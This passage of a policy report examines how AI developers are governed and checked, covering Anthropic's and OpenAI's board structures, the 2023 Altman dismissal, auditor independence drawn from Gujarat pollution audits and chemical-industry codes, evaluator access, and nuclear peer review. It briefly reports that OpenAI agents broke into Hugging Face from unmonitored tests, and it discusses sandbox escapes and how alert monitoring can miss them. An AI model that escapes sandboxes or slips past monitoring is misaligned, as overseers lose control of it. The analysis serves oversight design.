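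The trust's majority is also thinner than it looks. Sharma notes that one board seat needs approval from others as well as the trust. If that is one of the trust's four, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats by itself. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), found in early October that one of the trust's seats was empty. The trust's directors then held three of the six filled seats, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

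The trustees elect their own successors, so their independence depends heavily on who they are. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In October four of the five seats were filled by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They have distinguished careers to protect and little obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

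Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The founders include the chief executive and the president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board. On this reading, the executives whom the trust is supposed to restrain have a large say in whether it can, although they would need the employees' support. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), published in June before the filing, reported a related warning from the Harvard law scholars Fried and Reiter that a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust.

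Few outsiders could sue if the trustees neglected their duties. Sharma reports that shareholders who want to enforce the trust agreement must together hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year, and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, they would probably need shares worth about $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but members of the public can't.

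### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a charity and later created a business that could take investors' money. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26 per cent of the corporation after the change. It can also appoint and remove all the corporation's directors, a right OpenAI agreed to with California's attorney general.

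OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. But the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is stronger than any in the Joint Commitment, because the committee does not have to show that OpenAI broke a rule. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a condition that directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security matters, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission with those interests.

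This arrangement is weakened by overlap between the two boards. Many of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so replacing that board would require some of them to dismiss themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals but says of directors with both roles that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Exceptions include Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, who serves only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and observes the business's board without a vote.

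The directors of OpenAI's foundation choose their successors, and no shareholder can remove them. But state attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if the directors abandon the charity's purpose. The last check on OpenAI is therefore a public official, who obtained OpenAI's promises through the legal power to object to the restructuring. The promises may not be permanent, and Gioino reports that Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI might seek changes to its agreement.

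SpaceX, which owns xAI, has a much simpler structure. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* reports that Elon Musk has about 42 per cent of the financial stake but more than 80 per cent of the votes.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated alternative | Musk, as chief executive |
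| Who could block it | The board, and in some cases the trust | The foundation's safety committee, or the board | The board |
| Who could remove the people who block it | The trust (four directors) and the founders (three) | The foundation's board | Musk, through his votes |
| Who could override those at the top | Founders and employees acting together | Attorneys general, through the courts | No other shareholder |

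Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements are a real improvement on the one in the right-hand column, under which Musk could remove a director who defied him. But the table describes only legal powers, and earlier events at OpenAI had shown that such powers can have little effect in practice.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board formally had nearly complete authority. OpenAI's charity still directly controlled the company, the charity's directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars but had no seat on the board.

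Within days Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them admired Altman and also stood to lose money, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of those four directors left the board.

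An AI developer's board controls its name, contracts and property, but much of the company's value lies in its staff, who can leave and quickly resume their work at a rival with enough computers. By offering to hire all of OpenAI's staff, Microsoft came close to taking over the company without having a vote on its board or buying more shares. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that Microsoft later obtained a non-voting board seat, which it has since given up.

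Both sides can cite the episode as evidence. An independent review found that the board dismissed the chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. The board explained itself poorly, and the employees may have rescued the company from a bad decision. They might have accepted a two-week delay to fix a dangerous model. But the episode does show that a board can lose the company by dismissing a popular chief executive, so dismissal is a poor way to control everyday risks.

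The safety committee's power to halt a release is better suited to that job. A halt delays the release but leaves the chief executive in place, so directors might be willing to use it and employees might tolerate it. But a committee that held back OpenAI's best model for six months while competitors released theirs would probably face the same threat of departures, and Anthropic's trust could face it too. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which reduces their personal interest in a quick release, but their authority over the staff does not depend on how many shares they own.

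### Can corporate structure handle a catastrophe?

Board Agenda reported in December 2023 on an argument that Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, made a few weeks after Altman's return. He wrote that a company serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of both its investors and its executives, but that ingenious structures struggle to contain the profit motive. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this problem "amoral drift". In their account, a company that gives up profit on principle is worth more to someone who doesn't share the principle, and who can therefore afford to buy it. Special shares block an ordinary takeover, but they could not have stopped Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's staff.

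Tallarita thinks independence does not solve this, because directors with no financial stake also have no particular reason to pursue the social goal. They may need incentives to do so, or outsiders to examine their decisions. He also wants directors with enough "cognitive distance" from AI developers to see the risks differently. Neither of the two members of Anthropic's safety committee made his career in AI, which gives them plenty of distance but means they will depend more on the staff to explain what a test result means.

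Tallarita's main objection is that a safety-minded board would be too late to "pull the plug" if an AI system became uncontrollable. He concludes that corporate governance can help during a transition but cannot replace public control of catastrophic risks in the long term. A government would also be too late at that point. His conclusion is stronger for the period before a disaster, when a government can bind every developer at once, while a board can restrain only its own company and could lose staff to a competitor for being strict.

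McDonnell and Rozenshtein are more hopeful, partly because structures similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's have a long record. In Denmark, charitable foundations control many large businesses, including Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic. Studies generally find that such firms do as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. The more limited research on their social performance suggests that they do at least as well as ordinary firms. These findings count against the common assumption that directors become lazy or wasteful when no shareholder can remove them.

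The Danish record is weaker evidence that a foundation can stand in for a regulator. Novo Nordisk cannot sell a medicine in Europe or the United States until public authorities approve it, so its record shows how a foundation-owned company behaves under strict supervision. Most Danish foundations also do not have to hold back a product that could transform the world economy while rivals race to sell it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein acknowledge that rivals with an ordinary structure may attract money and engineers more easily. They also worry that impressive structures could lull regulators into doing less than they should.

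McDonnell and Rozenshtein propose that governments reward companies with good governance structures, for instance by inspecting them less often or favouring them for contracts. In the strictest version, only companies with an approved structure could develop AI, and they would still face regulation. They also suggest that a government could appoint one or a few of a company's directors, though not a majority. These appointees would hear the safety committee's reports directly and could question managers about them. However, other directors might speak less freely in front of the appointees and could still outvote them every time.

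## Outside auditors chosen by the company

Even government-appointed directors would learn most of what they knew about an AI developer from its managers. A board can get a second account from an external auditor. Accountants audit companies' books, and private inspectors check food factories, forests and fisheries. In almost every such market, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company.

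### From the contract to the report

Suppose an AI developer wants to assure its board that its sandboxes have no route to the internet. Several firms bid for the audit, including one known for being strict and another known for being easy to work with. The developer can get a favorable report without bribing anyone by hiring the second firm. Other auditors will notice which firms win contracts, which gives them a reason to be less strict.

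The fee adds to this pressure, because the auditor hopes to come back. Say it makes a profit of $1 million a year from this client and expects to keep the work for five more years if its report is favourable. An unfavourable report then costs it $5 million. A false favourable report costs it something only if somebody finds out. If the chance of that is 2 per cent, the penalty must exceed $250 million before honesty pays, since

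0.02 × $250 million = $5 million.

A penalty of $25 million would be enough to deter the auditor if the chance of exposure were 20 per cent. Penalties can be far more severe, as when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its client Enron, but even that may not deter an auditor who thinks exposure very unlikely. If somebody other than the developer picked next year's auditor, an unfavourable report would cost the auditor nothing.

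The contract also sets the scope of the audit. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, did not cover the tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. An auditor asked to check the monitoring could have examined every monitored project, found nothing wrong and written an accurate report.

Within the agreed scope, the auditor depends on what the company lets it see. A developer might demonstrate one well-prepared sandbox, or it might provide a full list of its sandboxes and let the auditor pick ten to attack. The auditor then compares its findings with a standard. Almost any sandbox would meet the standard "the company takes reasonable steps to isolate its models," whereas a sandbox that allowed even one outside connection would fail the standard "the sandbox blocks all outside connections."

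The draft report often goes to the manager who commissioned it, who can ask for milder wording. The board may get only a summary, and customers may see only a certificate that does not list what the auditor left out. If the full findings reach the board, the directors can order repairs, delay a launch or accept a promise to look into the problem. The auditor cannot compel repairs or a delay. It can resign, but the developer can then hire a more accommodating firm.

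### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing their auditors comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to send a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The written rules were strict. Audit teams had to be qualified, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

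In practice, nobody trusted the audit results. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), that a report could cost as little as $200. Plants in the study paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

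The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for reformed audits, and the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
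- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 50 per cent more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported about 84 per cent of readings at these plants as within the legal limit, but in the back-checks only 56 per cent were. Roughly 29 readings in every 100 were therefore false reports of compliance. The readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys were especially suspicious because so many fell just under the limit, where an invented figure would make a plant look compliant without standing out. Auditors reported 73 per cent of these readings as between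 three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent in the back-checks.

Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 in every 100 readings. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not hired it, so the change did not come from using better auditors. Some false reporting continued, since a suspicious number of readings still fell just below the limit.

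About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers also found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system than at the comparison plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The result depends partly on a few heavily polluting plants in the comparison group, and the difference shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1 per cent of readings. They argue against capping the readings because those plants had long records of violations.

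The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed because the plants polluted so heavily. For a common measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and the average reading was 191 at plants whose water got no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations on that measure would be about 43 milligrams, which is more than the limit itself but would still leave an average plant far above it.

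The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, because honest audits put them at real risk of being closed or losing their electricity. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the electricity company to cut a plant off in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. In the year before the trial, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once.

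Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they cannot tell which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the money helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change. The study also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors as auditors had with plants. The researchers tentatively estimated a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per plant. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its environmental audits, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

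### Why certification did not measurably reduce chemical accidents

Outside checks have a less impressive record in the US chemical industry. Its trade association, the American Chemistry Council, runs a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Since 2005 it has required every member to obtain outside certification and renew it every three years. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared accidents at members' plants with those at other chemical plants before and after the change, using records for 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. They found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents, even after allowing for the fact that firms chose whether to join.

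The study could easily have missed a modest improvement, because serious accidents are rare. An earlier draft, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), used a larger sample and counted only 150 accidents in 21,741 plant-years, about 55 of them at members' plants. The researchers think certification added no pressure because plants already had good reasons to prevent accidents. They cite other research in which members' pollution did fall after certification.

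The Gujarat and chemical results can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Duflo and colleagues compared auditors the plants had picked with auditors they had not, and found the plants' picks unreliable. Every plant in the trial was already supposed to have an outside audit, so the trial did not measure the effect of having one. Responsible Care members also hire their own certifiers, and from the Gujarat result alone one would have expected little from them.

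The certifiers' work was also less direct than that of the Gujarat auditors, who measured chimney emissions. A Responsible Care certifier checks whether a company has a system for planning, reviewing and improving its safety work, but a company can have a well-documented system and still run a dangerous plant. The Gujarat regulator could cut off a factory's power, whereas Li and colleagues note that the American Chemistry Council had never expelled a member for failing to comply. Outside checking seems to need both an auditor independent of the company and somebody who will act on the report. Neither study shows how much either achieves alone.

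### What the Joint Commitment leaves undefined

In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that the Joint Commitment does not specify who is qualified to audit the six companies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both meet the commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai's description of the gap is accurate, but she runs Schellman, a firm that sells such audits, and stands to gain if the rules favour established assessors.

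Desai gives the example of a firm that helped to design a developer's controls and then evaluates them. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, work to defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent review. She also wants their reports to state what they did not examine. These rules are sensible, and the last would have revealed that an assessment's scope left out OpenAI's unmonitored tests. But Gujarat also required auditors to be qualified, limited repeat business and threatened to bar those who cheated, and these measures achieved little while the plants chose and paid their auditors. Under Desai's proposals, the developer would still choose and pay its assessor.

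In the United States, companies choose and pay their financial auditors, but since 2002 a non-profit body that Congress created has decided who may audit listed companies, investigated bad audits and fined the firms responsible. This raises the chance of exposure and the size of the penalty, but auditors still have the hope of repeat business. The accord provides for no such body. A 2025 California bill proposed that the state license private certifiers of AI, which would at least have given a government a role in deciding who was qualified.

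AI companies could go further and copy the Gujarat reforms by paying into a common fund and having a body outside their control assign the auditors. With six companies and few qualified evaluators, random assignment would give less protection than it did among hundreds of factories. The assignments would also have to be long, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues give the same reason for suggesting that financial auditors serve terms of more than a year.

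Back-checks might be easier for AI than for factories, because a plant's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for another evaluator to retest. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder. The error in a soot reading can be measured, but an auditor who judges a developer's safeguards adequate may not learn for years, if ever, whether that was a mistake.

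The regulator is the part companies cannot supply themselves. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if an honest report of high pollution would cost them more than cleaning up. Under the accord, a bad report goes to a committee of the developer's own board, and no outside body has a duty to respond.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

The accord's wording, as Mascellino reports it, allows for an external "auditor or evaluator", which are different jobs. The timetable that followed blurs them further. The September text had asked for somebody to assess whether the company's controls work, but the companies then agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

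| | Testing a model | Auditing a company's controls |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What can this model do, and how does it behave? | Does the company do what it says it does? |
| Evidence | Test results, the model's written reasoning, attempts to break its safeguards | Logs, access records, interviews, samples of past decisions |
| Who usually does it | Technical evaluators such as METR, and government testers | Accountants and cybersecurity assessors |
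| What it can miss | A company that ignores the results | A control that works perfectly against the wrong danger |

An auditor could test whether staff follow OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing work after a severe alert by drawing 60 such alerts from the logs and checking what staff did. If they followed the rule every time, the true rate of breaches could still be as high as 5 per cent, by the same reasoning that applies to test flights. The result would be useful, and the check requires no special knowledge of AI.

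But the log contains only the dangers that the detectors noticed. To learn what they miss, the auditor would have to stage harmless escapes and check whether an alarm sounded, which requires someone who knows how models escape. Desai says both kinds of expertise are necessary and neither qualifies a person to assess everything. A developer that hired only one kind of firm could still meet the December deadline.

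Standards for the combined job are at an early stage. Desai praises a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a company that insures AI. It pairs SOC 2, a widely used examination of a firm's security and related controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. This suits a business deciding whether to buy an AI agent, but the board of a frontier developer has harder questions, such as whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

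In January 2026, AVERI, an institute founded by former OpenAI policy research head Miles Brundage, proposed grading audits of frontier developers on four levels, according to how much assurance they give. The lowest level resembles the limited outside testing that developers already arranged, and the highest would be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty. This scale would answer part of Desai's complaint, because a developer would have to say which level its audit had reached.

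### What evaluators get to see

An evaluator with only a customer's access can send requests to a model and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that this is too little. An evaluator who can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it can mount stronger attacks and is more likely to find abilities that ordinary requests do not bring out. They also wanted evaluators to see documents such as the developer's own test results and its account of how it trained the model.

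Developers have sometimes given auditors more access than customers get. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about training. In exchange, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one of the pressures in the Gujarat system. It still needs their permission to see an unreleased model, so a developer that disliked a report could choose not to invite it back.

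Companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access. Each outsider with access to a model's weights increases the risk of theft. Training methods are trade secrets, and an evaluator's employees may later work for a competitor. Logs can contain customers' private conversations. A company's lawyers may also worry that a written finding of danger will be used as evidence in court, although the public has less reason to sympathise with that concern.

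Most of these problems have workable answers. Casper and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run deep tests through software that doesn't expose the weights, or having them work on the developer's premises. Contracts can forbid evaluators to disclose secrets or, for a time, to join a rival. A confidentiality agreement becomes a problem when it also covers the evaluator's conclusions. It could keep the details of a flaw secret until the developer has fixed it and still let the evaluator publish how serious the flaw was and how much access the developer allowed.

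Weapons risks are harder for private evaluators to assess, because judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a nerve agent or a nuclear device may require classified knowledge. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against such weapons and secure computing among the federal government's resources that no private company can replicate. Government testers are the natural choice for this work, but under the June 2026 executive order a developer decides whether to give them access.

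Evaluators also need to talk to staff, who know which tests were rushed and which logs are worth reading. OpenAI's disputed firing of Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR, has given other employees a reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible. An audit contract could reduce their fear of speaking by naming the employees the evaluator may question in private, stating in advance what they may disclose, and sending disputes about disclosure to the board committee rather than to their managers.

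## Industry bodies and peer pressure

An outside auditor can take months to learn how an AI developer works, but engineers at a rival already understand most of it. They also have a reason to care about its safety, because one company's disaster could lead to strict new laws for all of them. Industry safety bodies try to use this knowledge and motive. The most admired of these bodies is in the US nuclear power industry.

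### Inspection by fellow operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies operating other reactors realised that another accident might close every reactor, since the country could make electricity in other ways. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes the head of Detroit Edison telling other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee".

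Every company that operates a US nuclear power plant belongs to INPO. Members' dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million, and its staff of roughly 375 includes engineers on loan from the members. According to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), INPO also expected to borrow 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. For a full review, 18 to 25 people study the plant's data, watch its staff at work and observe how control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. They compare what they see with standards that INPO and the industry wrote together. They then tell the company's chief executive what needs fixing, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). INPO later checks that the company has fixed the problems.

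The ratings got much of their force from a yearly meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives how every company had done, by name. "It kind of hits you right between the eyeballs", one of them recalled. The best performers received a plaque, and the worst went through a frank discussion of their problems.

INPO keeps its ratings and reports from the public. At first it sent its reports to every member, but *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) notes that staff had toned them down to spare nervous chief executives. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive later said that discussions became more candid. But because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether INPO's judgements are sound. Members also try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits.

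Nuclear operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. INPO shares its reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned collectively by the industry. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) warns that a suspended member would find it harder to get insurance, although INPO had never had to suspend one. Reactor owners also share liability for accidents under federal law, and each can owe up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe more than $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

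### What the regulator did

INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the two do different jobs:

| | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Excellence, often beyond what the law requires | Compliance with federal rules |
| Inspection | Visiting teams of peers, plus continuous review of plant data | Inspectors based at the plants, plus visiting specialists |
| Who sees the results | The company and its insurer, with ratings shared among chief executives | Mostly the public |
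| Response to a bad plant | Advice, pressure on the chief executive and board, suspension of membership | Fines and orders to shut down |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, rely on each other. The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects and accepts INPO's system for accrediting training. If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules, it must make sure the NRC is informed.

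Taylor and Wolak present the Peach Bottom plant, where operators slept on duty, as an example of INPO's power. INPO's evaluators found that managers would not enforce standards, and found serious problems again a year later. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive and met him, without much success. INPO then formed an industry panel, which criticised the senior managers so harshly that the board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted.

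The top managers left in 1988, while the NRC's shutdown order was still in force. The plant earned nothing while it was closed, so the board had a strong financial reason to listen to the panel. INPO had understood what was wrong with the company, but it probably could not have forced the change without the NRC's order.

INPO can also call on the regulator directly. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO had twice shown the NRC INPO's assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because companies knew that ignoring INPO might lead the NRC to act.

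### Who made the reactors safer?

US reactors have improved substantially since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced running nonstop, and shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007, INPO put the median output above 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had each fallen by a factor of seven.

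It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this. The NRC tightened its own oversight after the same accident, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. Taylor and Wolak list other causes. Ownership became concentrated in fewer, more experienced companies. State regulators, and later competitive electricity markets, began to reward plants for producing more. An emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so owners had good commercial reasons to avoid one.

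Some evidence fits the idea that peer pressure helped. Taylor and Wolak cite research in which the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell most at the plants that had performed worst before Three Mile Island. Peer pressure should affect the worst performers most, but a regulator that concentrates on them should have the same effect.

No US power reactor has melted down since 1979, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation. By the same statistical rule that applies to test flights, the true rate could still be as high as one meltdown in 1,500 reactor-years, or about one every 16 years for a fleet of today's size. Neither INPO's teams nor the NRC's inspectors caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse before it had eaten deep into the reactor's lid, but INPO did spread the lesson well by having managers at every US plant study the case.

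INPO deserves credit for finding weaknesses and teaching companies how to fix them, and the NRC for making it dangerous to ignore either body. INPO has always operated alongside the NRC, so no one knows how well it would perform alone.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called the review process of the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has justified plans for fewer NRC inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit without knowing what the NRC would require. If the NRC cuts back its oversight because INPO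 is effective, it may weaken one of the reasons companies listen to INPO.

### A chemical code without penalties

The chemical industry also tried peer pressure, but with much weaker enforcement. Its US trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster, and required every member to adopt it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions, and each company graded its own progress.

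King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution. They followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers, and then improved more slowly than non-members.

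The comparison could be unfair to the code, because companies chose whether to join and members might have had plants that were harder to clean up. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Their study gives no sign that the code sped up improvement, but it is weaker evidence that the code slowed it down.

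In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Because companies choose whether to join, they looked for circumstances that made a company more likely to do so but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant under the code for reasons unconnected with Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase would cancel about four years of progress.

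This method fails if a company that cleans up one plant finds it cheaper to clean up its others. The researchers also had no figures for each plant's output and used its number of employees instead, so a plant that raised its output per worker would look dirtier than it was. An earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, mostly found no change in pollution per employee, though several of its calculations showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution. The failure to reduce pollution is therefore better established than the size of any increase.

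The same two economists reached a much more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other plants, according to the study's accompanying slides (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*). Members may, however, have run more dangerous plants, so the economists again needed a factor that affected membership but not accidents.

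To estimate how membership affected accidents, the study used the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal law already required it to cut. A company with a large share could join at little extra cost because it had to cut those emissions anyway. The equipment that captures fumes does little to prevent explosions, so the share was unlikely to affect accidents directly. The study estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent.

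That figure probably overstates the effect. It implies that members would otherwise have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at non-members. It is also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. Companies that emit more of the regulated chemicals may also run riskier processes, which would undermine the method.

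The economists also compared members' plants with similar plants outside the scheme. This matching lowered the estimate to 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of very roughly 30 per cent. Matching cannot account for differences that nobody recorded, but even the smaller estimate would mean about $180 million a year in avoided losses.

### Why accidents might fall while pollution did not

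One interpretation is that the code worked only where companies themselves bore the harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and raises its insurance premiums. Toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals. A code that gets chief executives to focus on safety would then be enough to prevent explosions, but not to persuade them to spend money for the neighbours' benefit.

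Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a similar explanation but add that accidents are cheaper to prevent than pollution. Better management can prevent many accidents, whereas cutting pollution often means rebuilding part of the plant. The studies cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because accidents were both cheaper to prevent than pollution and more costly to the company.

The interpretation also predicts that membership would leave pollution unchanged, so it cannot explain an increase on its own. To explain one, King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen" that shields poor performers from outside pressure. The research on compulsory outside certification fits this interpretation somewhat better. Other researchers found that members' pollution fell, but Li and colleagues found no measurable change in accidents. Companies may have needed outside pressure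 only where other people bore the harm.

If the interpretation is right, an AI industry code would help most with failures that already cost developers money, such as a model deleting a customer's files, and least with a catastrophe whose victims are mostly strangers to them. But the accident study counted events that killed or injured a few people, so it is weak evidence of how a code affects disasters on the scale of Bhopal.

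### What one company's accident costs its rivals

The "hostage" idea can be tested with share prices. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), examined 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For each one, they measured how far the share prices of other companies in the industry departed from expected values over the following five days.

Before Bhopal, a typical accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 per cent. After Responsible Care began, the loss was negligible. Other things changed over those two decades, but Barnett and King found no sign that investors had gradually forgotten Bhopal.

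The improvement came because accidents at member companies no longer made investors worry about the rest of the industry. Non-members benefited as much as members did, so a company could benefit without joining. Such free riding threatens any voluntary scheme.

Barnett and King think the code worked by keeping people informed. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and members helped one another respond quickly after an accident. Investors may have been right to worry less if accidents were becoming rarer. But members repaired the industry's reputation without cutting their pollution any faster than other companies. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to reassure the public, which sometimes costs less than improving safety.

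### Could AI developers build an INPO?

Researchers often look to nuclear technology for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. These works commonly warn that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that AI advances faster, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can help identify which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

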